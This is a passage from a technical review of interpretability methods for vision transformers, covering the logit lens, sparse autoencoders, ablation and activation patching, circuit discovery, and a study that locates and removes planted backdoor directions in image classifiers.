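The lens can also compare two versions of a model. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with added blur or noise. These were ordinary corruptions, although "adversarial" usually refers to changes designed to fool a model. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy or clean images. Training on noise did not help with blur.

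Gao and colleagues then applied the lens to [CLS] after each block. On corrupted images, the original and fine-tuned models gave the correct class about the same probability in the early layers. The models trained on the strongest corruption gave it a higher probability in the middle to late layers, and it reached the top of their rankings at an earlier layer than in the original model. The shift was larger for blur than for noise.

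The researchers suggest that the improvement may arise in those layers. The lens can't confirm this, because an earlier change may become visible only when a later layer writes it in a direction that the class matrix reads. The average first correct layer also excludes images that a model misclassifies at every layer, so it may cover different images for different models.

Gao and colleagues found less change with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on the output of the penultimate block and compared the directions active for a clean image with those active for its blurred copy. The similarities had almost the same distribution before and after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues conclude that the improvement may not depend on fundamentally different features, although two models with different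 dictionaries could produce the same distribution.

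## Sparse features in the residual stream

The logit lens can describe a vector only in terms of the model's classes. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Gao and colleagues used to compare their fine-tuned models, learns a set of directions from the residual stream vectors. Researchers then look at images to work out what each direction represents.

### Why single neurons are hard to name

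Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so the simplest approach, naming each neuron after the images that activate it most, can mislead. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, describe ViTs as more polysemantic than CNNs. The usual explanation, which Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) repeat in *Prisma*, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as fur, that the network represents as a direction in the space of its vectors.

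A stream with two coordinates can hold three features if they rarely occur together. Suppose that fur has the direction (0.6, 0.8), grass (0.8, −0.6) and sky (−1, 0). A furry patch might have the vector (3, 4) and a grassy one (4.4, −2.8). Both have a large first coordinate, so the patches with the highest values there would be a mixture of fur and grass.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions instead of the coordinates. Its encoder turns a token's vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the vector. In the version that Kim and colleagues use,

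$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary of directions, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises

$$L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\|^2, \qquad \epsilon = x-\hat x .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, $\hat\epsilon$ approximates that error using "dead" features, which have stopped activating. This term brings some of them back into use. Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/32.

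An older version sets negative activations to zero and penalizes the size of the rest, instead of fixing $k$. Its loss is $L = \text{MSE}(\hat x, x) + \lambda\,\text{mean}(|z|)$, where MSE is the mean squared error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this loss to reconstruct 768-number patch vectors from a dictionary of 8,192 features.

In the example, let $k$ be 1, let $b$ be zero and let the encoder use the same three directions as the decoder. The grassy patch (4.4, −2.8) then scores 0.4 for fur, 5.2 for grass and −4.4 for sky. TopK keeps only grass, and the decoder returns

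$$\hat x = 5.2\,(0.8,\,-0.6) = (4.16,\ -3.12).$$

The squared error of the reconstruction is 0.16 and the squared length of $x$ is 27.2. Researchers call the ratio of the two, here 0.6%, the fraction of variance unexplained.

### What 6,600 features respond to

Kim and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual streams of a supervised ViT-B/16, a CLIP model and a DINOv2 with registers, and kept the autoencoders with an unexplained fraction below 0.15. They then inspected 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in all, which implies 11 layers for each of the three 12-block models.

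They named features from the patches that activated them most, because a feature in an early layer may be active in only one patch, and the whole photograph would then reveal little. In a blind test, raters looked at these patches for a random mix of features and neurons and judged whether each was interpretable. Sixteen students without training in the field did the same. Both groups rated features higher than neurons in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to patterns such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

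Features in the early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and other local patterns, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. One feature in the first layer (layer 0) detected L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fell inside a single patch. A feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

A feature's name, if based on its strongest activations, may not fit the weaker ones, and people can see a pattern in almost any small set of pictures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are partly subjective, although they cross-checked them. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such explanations as hypotheses to be tested.

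Kim and colleagues tested some labels on new images. For features that seemed to detect curves, they drew curves at many angles and curvatures and recorded the activations. Each detector in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered all angles. This is better evidence than the ratings, because the features behaved as their labels implied on images that nobody had used to choose the labels.

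#### Position

Some features respond to a place in the picture regardless of what it shows. To find them automatically, Kim and colleagues measured how much a patch's position reveals about whether the feature is active. With $T$ patches, $f_p$ for how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $f$ for how often it is active overall,

$$I = \frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\Big[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\Big].$$

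A feature that is equally common at every position scores zero. One that is always active in a single row of a 14 by 14 grid, and never elsewhere, scores about 0.26. Kim and colleagues counted features scoring above 0.05 as position detectors. A feature active at exactly one of the 196 patches would not be counted, because it scores only about 0.03, but Kim and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

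In the early layers, these features cover particular rows, columns or small areas. In deeper layers their patterns are more diffuse, probably because attention has mixed the tokens. Together, the detectors cover the whole grid.

### Replacing the computation with features and links

A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. Kim and colleagues therefore built what they call a residual replacement model, a graph whose nodes are the features in each layer and whose links join features in neighbouring layers. Each layer also has an error node for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The graph has no nodes for attention heads or MLPs. They also average each feature's activation over all tokens, so the graph shows which features were active but not where in the image.

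The strength of a link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is an estimate of how much $u$ affects the class score through $d$:

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u') .$$

Here the score $m$ is the logit of the chosen class minus the average of all logits, and $u'$ is the median activation of feature $u$ over the dataset. For example, if $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to $m$, the link has a strength of $3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. This is a linear approximation, so it has the same problems as gradients in ViTs. Kim and colleagues use the LibraGrad corrections to reduce these problems.

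To find the part of the graph that matters for one photograph, the method picks the $k$ most important features in the last layer. In the layer before, it picks the $k$ features with the strongest links to those already chosen, and so on back to the input. The result is a circuit, which takes a few seconds to compute.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the researchers kept three features per layer. Layers 0 to 5 mainly had features for green. A detector for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smith apples combined colour and shape, and it dominated the final score.

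The same procedure can explain a feature instead of a class. For a detector of upward-bulging curves in layer 3, the circuit ran from colour contrasts through lines to simpler curves, much as earlier researchers had found in a CNN. For a feature that responds to the left side of objects, the circuit contained several position detectors but also an error node, so part of the explanation does not correspond to any named feature.

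### How faithful the circuits are

Kim and colleagues measured how much of the class score a circuit $C$ reproduces, compared with the full graph $G$ and an empty circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

If the score is 10 for the full graph, 2 for the empty one and 8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 75%. They computed faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images for circuits of many sizes, capped values at 100% and averaged over the sizes.

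| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, without the corrected gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The features outperform neurons by a large margin in all three models, which is good evidence that they are better units for describing the computation. However, the 94.1% is a share of one class score, and a circuit could reproduce that score through steps the model doesn't use.

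Kim and colleagues therefore also removed a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activations of its features in later layers fell. In the supervised ViT, they fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. Their version of an older method for CNNs did slightly better on this measure, at 57.2%, but its faithfulness was only 56.3%. The older method selects units by their effect on the next layers and the new one by their effect on the class score, so each does best on the measure closest to its selection criterion.

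In a third test, removing the circuit eliminated 99.6% of the score. But removing random features eliminated 78.1%, so this test is less informative.

### Removing a misleading feature

In ImageNet, photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and models learn to treat graffiti as evidence for the class. Kim and colleagues examined seven classes with known problems of this kind. For each class, they built the circuit for a single image, looked for the misleading feature and switched it off. In the freight car circuit, the final class feature drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

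They then compared the class scores of images that contained the real object with those of images that contained only the misleading cue. On average across classes, the image with the real object scored higher in 85.4% of such pairs before the change and 90.4% after it. A specialised method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 91.7%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell only from 84.9% to 84.8% after the change.

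This supports the names as well as the circuits, because switching off a feature called "graffiti" had the effect one would expect from its name. But the researchers knew in advance which classes had a problem and chose images that showed it. Finding a misleading cue that nobody suspects would be harder.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A small reconstruction error can still affect the prediction. Suppose the row for "cat" in the grass example is (6, 8), which points in the direction of fur. The original vector gives a cat logit of 4, but the reconstruction gives 0 because the missing 0.6% contained all the evidence for the cat.

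Researchers check for such losses by replacing the original vector with its reconstruction and letting the model finish its computation. Joseph and colleagues did this for every layer of two models in Prisma, an open-source toolkit for image and video models. In DINO, the classification loss was 1.885 with the original vectors. Substitution raised it most after the third block, by 0.12 to 2.006, and slightly lowered it in some later blocks. Removing the vectors raised it to about 7.

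The figures for CLIP are harder to interpret. Its loss was 6.76 with the original vectors and 6.91 with none, the same as a uniform guess among 1,000 classes. The range is so narrow probably because the calculation omitted the large factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores. The reconstructions usually recovered over 99% of the difference between the two losses.

#### [CLS] and patch tokens

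Joseph and colleagues trained some autoencoders on all of CLIP's tokens and others on [CLS] or the patch tokens alone. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 49,152 features. The table covers the autoencoders trained with a penalty instead of a fixed $k$.

| Measure | After block 1 | After block 7 | After block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per token, all tokens | 1,111 | 1,718 | 1,405 |
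| Active features in [CLS], same autoencoder | 40 | 321 | 1,189 |
| Variance explained, [CLS] only | 82% | 92% | 65% |
| Dictionary in use, [CLS] only | 4% | 29% | 100% |
| Variance explained, patches only | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Dictionary in use, patches only | 100% | 100% | 56% |

[CLS] starts from the same vector for every photograph, so a few features are enough to describe it early on. Joseph and colleagues interpret the later rise in the number of features, and the decline for patch tokens, as information moving from the patches to [CLS]. The penalty's strength also differed between layers, which may account for part of the pattern.

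The substitution test provides little information about tokens that don't affect the answer. For patch tokens after block 12, the reconstruction recovered 100% of the loss, but CLIP uses only [CLS] at that point, so any replacement would have given the same result. For [CLS] after the same block, recovery was 84%. An autoencoder with $k$ set to 64 explained 84% of the variance of that token, and substituting its output slightly lowered the loss. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may remove noise.

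CLIP's vectors have 768 entries, so 768 independent directions are enough to write any of them exactly. A reconstruction with more than 1,000 active features can therefore be accurate without being any simpler than the original coordinates. By comparison, autoencoders for the text model GPT-2 use 12 to 74 active features per token. Forcing the number down does not reliably remove polysemantic features, which Joseph and colleagues still found with $k$ at 64 and 128.

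Classification also seems to depend on many weak features. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), an ordinary autoencoder gave 34.9% ImageNet accuracy with 50 features switched on and 63.7% with all 49,152. A new design raised accuracy to 60.0% with 50 features but only to 65.1% with all of them, so some of the apparent need for weak features comes from the autoencoder rather than the image model.

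*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests a related kind of network, which predicts a layer's output from sparse features of earlier layers. When the researchers replaced the [CLS] token's activations with these predictions, the accuracy of two CLIP models stayed almost the same or rose slightly on three datasets. For patch tokens, accuracy depended strongly on which layers they replaced.

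#### Errors hidden by one large direction

High explained variance can also be misleading when the vectors differ mainly along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance of patch tokens in the base-sized DINOv2. An autoencoder reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so if $w$ is its share of the variance,

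$$\text{error outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{total error}}{1-w} .$$

The total unexplained fraction was only 0.013, but outside the dominant direction it was 0.343, about 26 times as large. Registers reduced the direction's share to about 4% and made the two fractions nearly equal. This is somewhat surprising because Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in the smaller DINOv2 models. However, they measured the final output, whereas Delisle and Tan used an intermediate block.

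The aircraft study reports 99.78% explained variance on vectors that were centred but not rescaled. If one direction dominated these vectors as much as in DINOv2, the unexplained 0.22% would amount to nearly 6% of the variance in the other directions. Kim and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because they normalised their vectors and used a DINOv2 model with registers. In GPT-2, normalising each vector made the two error figures nearly equal.

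### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same vectors from different random starting values can learn different features. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that only 30% of the features learned from a Llama text model recurred in a second run. In their own tests on text models, the features that mattered most to the output were often the least stable. Of the 50 most important features in GPT-2, an average of 47 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

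They trace this to the dominant direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct it from one feature that points the same way or from several features whose components in other directions cancel out. TopK doesn't favor either solution, so each run learns a different set of features. Removing any feature from a set that relies on cancellation damages the output, which makes that feature look important.

Such features are also hard to name. For the 100 most important ones in one text model, descriptions written by a language model predicted where the features would be active with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The score rose to 0.73 when the dominant direction was removed before training. With that direction removed, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of features did across whole dictionaries.

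An intervention can be valid even if the dictionary is unstable. Switching off the graffiti feature made the ViT rely less on graffiti, whether or not another run would have produced the same feature. But the instability is evidence against treating the 6,600 features as the definitive set for these models. Another study that Delisle and Tan cite supports a middle position. It found that individual features often fail to recur, but that the spaces they span together mostly do.

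### Directions with a known meaning

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) studies models with a deliberately planted behavior, so the right answer is known in advance, unlike with ordinary features. A backdoored model classifies normal images correctly but assigns a fixed wrong class to any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger.

The researchers did not use a sparse autoencoder. They passed images with and without the trigger through ViT-B/16 classifiers and averaged the difference between the two vectors at each layer, which gives one direction $r$ per layer. They then chose one layer's direction for each model, scaled to length 1, and removed it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

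$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\top}W .$$

After the removal, the share of triggered images assigned to the planted class fell from 97.7% to 6.7% across 33 models. The share classified correctly rose from 2.1% to 64.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.0%. The removal did not work for one type of trigger on one dataset.

Adding the direction to clean images produced the planted class in 93.7% of cases when the researchers changed all tokens and in 67.6% when they changed only [CLS]. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct class less often, in 53.8% and 21.3% of cases respectively.

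The layer at which the [CLS] direction began to work depended on the trigger. Subtle changes spread over the whole image reached [CLS] in earlier layers than visible, fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues think this is because each patch token can detect a subtle change by itself, whereas a fixed pattern looks different in every patch and requires detectors that depend on position.

These results support the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that a ViT can represent a property as a direction and use it to classify. They don't show that an autoencoder would have found the direction, because the researchers needed the trigger to compute it. Their attempt to detect backdoors from the weights alone worked for some subtle triggers but failed for visible patches. Training autoencoders on the same models, without access to the trigger, would show whether a learned feature matches the backdoor's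 direction.

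## Ablation, activation patching and circuits

Karayalçin and colleagues confirmed that their backdoor directions mattered by removing them and running the network again. This kind of experiment measures a direction's effect, which can differ from its contribution and even have the opposite sign.

In the toy model, the sky patch contributes 0.14 to the cat logit, but masking it raises that logit from 1.14 to 3.33 because the face then gets more attention. Masking the face instead leaves weights of 0.125 for [CLS] and 0.875 for the sky:

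$$x_{\text{cls}} = 0.125\,(0,0) + 0.875\,(0.2,0.2) = (0.175,\ 0.175).$$

Both logits are now 0.175, so the model has no preference between "cat" and "dog".

### Direct, indirect and total effects

The total effect of a component is the output with it minus the output without it, after everything downstream has recomputed. The direct effect is the part that goes straight to the output, with everything else held at its original value. The rest is the indirect effect, which arises because removing the component changes other parts of the computation (in the toy model, the attention weights).

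| Patch removed | Direct effect on the cat logit | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.00 | −0.035 | 0.965 |
| Sky | 0.14 | −2.33 | −2.19 |

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, defines the indirect effect separately, by keeping the component in place but giving everything downstream the values it would have without the component. For the sky, this gives −2.19 instead of −2.33, because a value vector with an attention weight of zero adds nothing. Under this definition, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

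### What to put in place of a component

Ablation usually replaces the output of a component inside the network, such as an attention head. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that Michel and colleagues used zero ablation in 2019 to test BERT's 144 heads, the same number as in ViT-B/16, and found that most contributed little.

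Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, which the head may never produce in normal use. Mean ablation inserts an average output instead, and resample ablation inserts the head's output for another input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report the main argument for resampling in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that can occur.

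The choice of replacement changes the result. Suppose half the toy model's photographs show cats, whose faces have the value vector (5, 1), and half show dogs, whose faces have (1, 5). The next table shows the effect of replacing the face's value vector in a cat photograph while keeping the attention weights fixed.

| Value vector of the face | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
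| Original (5, 1) | 1.14 | 0.34 | 69% |
| Zero (0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 50% |
| Mean (3, 3) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 50% |
| From a dog photograph (1, 5) | 0.34 | 1.14 | 31% |

The cat logit falls by 1.00, 0.40 or 0.80. Resampling from a dog photograph also adds evidence for "dog", while resampling from another cat photograph would change nothing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three replacements on one scale. They take two inputs with opposite answers, for which a component has the activations $a$ and $a'$, with midpoint $m$. Replacing $a$ with the value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

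$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a} .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 inserts the activation from the other input. The difference between the face's two coordinates is 4 for the cat and −4 for the dog, so zero and mean ablation are both doses of 0, and substituting the dog's vector is a dose of −1. Zero and mean ablation agree here because the two values are symmetrical around zero. In real networks, the dose depends on the input, so two studies that both report removing a head may have disturbed it by different amounts.

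### When other components compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one changes little, even though removing both changes a lot. Kadem and Zheng point out that researchers who test components one at a time assume each has the same effect whether or not the others are present, and that this assumption often fails because heads interact through the residual stream.

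Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of CLIP's layer 9 neurons with their averages and let the rest of the network recompute, which left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%. When they averaged out only what these neurons sent through later attention heads, accuracy was 29.6%, even though this removes less. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss.

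Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components are active all along and work against the one that the researcher removes, rather than switching on after damage as the term suggests. Suppose an early neuron adds 5 to the difference between two logits, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the early one adds, in this case 2, so the difference is 3. Deleting the early neuron removes both the 5 and the −2, so the difference falls by 3, not 5. The later neuron followed the same rule throughout, although it seems to have repaired part of the damage.

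To tell the two explanations apart, they varied the dose in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If $E_r$ is the effect of a later component $r$ on the verdict, a constant opposition predicts a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda ,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ for a component that opposes the signal. A backup would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others to within a median of 9% of its range.

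Those two doses lay between the ones used for fitting, so other smooth curves might have worked as well. The researchers had also chosen the 81 components because of their connection to words about truth and falsity. Compensation may be more diffuse elsewhere. In one of the language models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), when a head was removed, the 1,000 neurons that changed most in the last MLP accounted for only about half of that layer's total change. Neither study tested image classifiers, but opposing contributions add in the same way in any residual stream.

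### Patching between two images

Activation patching is a controlled form of resampling. It uses a clean image, which the model classifies correctly, and a corrupted version without the evidence for the class. The researcher runs the model on both and copies an activation from one run into the other. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) lists interchange interventions, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing as other names for the method.

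Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original one, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Suppose the corrupted toy image shows a wall instead of the face, with the value vector (0.2, 0.2) and the same attention weights. Both logits are then 0.18. Copying the face's original value vector into this run restores the original logits of 1.14 and 0.34. If two heads carried the same evidence, the first test could show that neither is necessary, and the second could show that each is sufficient.

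Corrupting text is relatively easy. In a common test for language models, the prompt is a sentence such as "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to", and the answer is "Jessica". Changing the names removes the evidence for the answer without changing the grammar or length.

A good corrupted image for activation patching has to look as if the object had never been there. A cat in a photograph covers many patches, some only partly, so removing it means changing a whole region rather than a single token. A grey rectangle would remove the cat but add a shape and a colour that the model may respond to. The difference in activations would then reflect the rectangle as well as the missing cat.

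### Vi-CD: circuits made of connections

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses such images to find the connections inside a ViT that are enough to recognise a class. Its method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), adapts an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues developed for language models. Its circuits consist of connections between heads and MLPs, whereas those of Kim and colleagues linked sparse features.

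The nodes of the graph are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, an edge can represent what one component contributes to a later component's input. All the heads in a block share one input node to keep the graph small, but each has its own outgoing edges. A ViT-B with 12 blocks of 12 heads has 2,041 possible edges in this graph. With separate inputs for the queries, keys and values of every head, it would have 32,491.

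The corrupted images come from ForAug, a version of ImageNet in which software has cut out the labelled object and filled the hole with plausible background. For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly. With $x$ for the photograph, $\tilde x$ for its inpainted version and $r_u$ for what component $u$ writes, component $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big),$$

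where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. An edge outside the circuit still carries a signal, but the signal comes from the picture without the object.

Pruning starts with all edges in the circuit and works backwards from the logits. For each edge, the algorithm switches to the corrupted signal and checks a score based on the target class's logit. If the score worsens by less than a threshold, the algorithm removes the edge from the circuit and keeps its signal corrupted when testing the next edge. Żukowska and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, aiming for a sparse circuit that kept over 80% of the model's performance.

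They then measured faithfulness by how often the model still recognised the target class when only the circuit's edges carried the original signal. Pruning had used a logit score, so using accuracy here makes the test a little more independent, although they had already chosen the thresholds with performance in mind.

On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, Vi-CD kept near-perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. The strongest alternative needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. Results on OpenCLIP were similar.

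The alternatives estimate the effect of every edge from gradients instead of testing each edge. Syed and colleagues proposed the basic version, edge attribution patching, for language models and found that it outperformed the slower algorithm there. On the ViT-B it was hardly better than removing edges at random. A variant that averages gradients over several steps did better. The problems with gradients that Mehri and colleagues found in ViTs may partly explain these results, but Żukowska and colleagues did not test this. Vi-CD is accurate but needs more computation, since it has to patch every edge at least once.

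#### What the accuracy figure measures

The faithfulness test uses only photographs of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every picture would score 100% for zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by joining the circuits of two classes and testing the union on photographs of both. They report that these unions could separate the two classes without further training.

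The inpainted images also leave the background intact. An edge that carries only information about the water around a boat has the same signal in both runs, so removing it from the circuit changes nothing and the algorithm prunes it. That signal still flows when the researchers test the circuit, so information about the water could help a "boat" circuit pass without being part of the circuit. The low accuracy of random circuits on OpenCLIP suggests that the background alone is usually not enough, but the 200 edges describe how the model uses the object when the background information is already present.

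Żukowska and colleagues regard the exclusion of background cues as an advantage, which it is for studying object recognition. To test whether a classifier relies on water, a researcher would need the opposite pair, which keeps the boat and replaces the background.

### Several circuits for one class

To see whether a class has one circuit, Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. The resulting circuits had a Jaccard similarity (the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either) between 0.6 and 0.8. At a similarity of 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges share about 165.

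About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. Related classes shared more edges than unrelated ones. In OpenCLIP, for example, the Pembroke corgi circuit resembled the Cardigan corgi circuit more than the revolver circuit.

The researchers interpret the variation as redundancy in the model. Suppose an MLP writes "cat" whenever at least one of two heads detects whiskers. If the algorithm tests the first head's edge first, removing it doesn't change the output, so the algorithm prunes that edge and then has to keep the second. If it tests the second edge first, it keeps the first instead. Either circuit is sufficient, so neither is the only one the model could use.

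Some of the variation must have another cause, because the similarity rose steadily as the number of photographs grew from 8 to 128. With few images, whether a borderline edge is kept depends more on chance, and one different decision early in the pruning can alter later ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of language models, cites evidence that gradient-based scores for edges vary widely between inputs. The 128-image circuits for a class are best read as samples from a range of sufficient circuits, and the edges that recur across them are better evidence about the model than the rest.

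### Steering a circuit

A circuit that suffices in a patching experiment might still be a poor guide to changing the model's behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which someone adds a word such as "orange" to a photograph and CLIP classifies the word instead of the object. They searched for the circuit that carries the attack by using the photograph with the added word as the clean input and the original as the corrupted one, the reverse of the usual roles.

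For every component $j$ in the circuit and every patch $p$, they averaged the difference between the two normalised signals to get a direction $v_{j,p}$. When the model runs, they subtract part of whatever points in that direction:

$$h_p^{\text{new}} = h_p - \alpha\,\max(0, c_p)\,v_{j,p}, \qquad c_p = \frac{h_p\cdot v_{j,p}}{\|v_{j,p}\|^2+\epsilon} .$$

If the signal is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), a strength $\alpha$ of 0.4 turns the signal into (1.8, 4).

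| OpenCLIP with steering | One large text | Many small texts | Text along the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, before and after | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers report each result at a strength chosen to reduce successful attacks by 90%, so the drop in attack success is less informative than the change in accuracy. For large text, the model lost only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on clean photographs and gained 15.3 on attacked ones. Suppressing text along the border caused a larger loss of accuracy.

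Steering the same number of random edges lowered accuracy about as much but reduced attacks far less, so the choice of edges matters. The circuit had a smaller advantage over random edges in a second experiment, which measured how often CLIP matched an innocent photograph with a caption into which an attacker had inserted words for weapons. Steering with the circuit for "assault rifle" reduced this rate from 11.68% to 5.15%, while steering random edges reduced it to 9.09%. About 40% of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding the right circuit.

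These results support the claim that the text influences the prediction through connections in the circuits. They do not rule out other routes, since some attacks still succeeded. Steering also relies on a direction learned from pairs of images, and the researchers use the circuit to choose where to apply it.

### Paths of single neurons

Heads and MLPs are large units. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, instead look for one influential MLP neuron in every layer, which gives a path of 12 neurons out of the 36,864 in ViT-B/16. They build the path from the first layer upwards, each time adding the neuron that most increases a joint score for the whole set. With $\bar w_n$ for the neurons' activations and $F$ for the probability of the image's label, the score is

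$$\text{JAS} = \Big(\sum_n \bar w_n\Big)\int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\ldots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha .$$

This score is close to Integrated Gradients, but it multiplies the sum of all activations by the sum of all gradients, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies each neuron's activation by its own gradient. The score is therefore not the change in probability that the neurons cause. For the larger ViT-L/32, it averaged 1.0086, even though a probability can change by at most 1.

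The interventions give better evidence than the score. Setting the 12 neurons in the path to zero lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 2.4%, and doubling their activations raised it by 2.0%. Removing the most active neuron in each layer hardly changed accuracy. In MAE, a ViT pre-trained to fill in missing parts of images, removing the path lowered accuracy by 26.5%. Doubling can't be used to improve a classifier, because finding the neurons requires the correct label.

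Photographs of the same class tended to share neurons, and similar classes had similar paths. Wang and colleagues also kept a few frequent neurons per layer for each class and zeroed random shares of the others. Accuracy remained robust, and they conclude that most neurons are redundant. As with Vi-CD, a model that has become biased towards one class can score well when it is tested on that class alone.

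The method finds a set of neurons that matter together, and it leaves out the attention heads. It never tests a connection between two neurons, although the word "path" suggests a signal that passes from one to the next.

### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the variation between samples by keeping only components that recur. The method starts with 50 images of a class, deletes each one with a probability of 60%, and runs an existing circuit method on the rest. After 1,000 repetitions, a component enters the circuit if it is reliably present in more than 95% of the runs, and stays out if it is reliably absent from more than 95%. The procedure treats all other components as undecided and also leaves them out.

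This comes with a guarantee. If $p$ is the probability of deletion and $\tau$ the required share of runs, each certified decision stays the same when someone adds, removes or replaces up to

$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

images, with 99.9% confidence. For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. Covering more changes requires deleting more images in each run. In a CNN, the method could cover 59 changes without losing accuracy, but only with 1,000 images per class.

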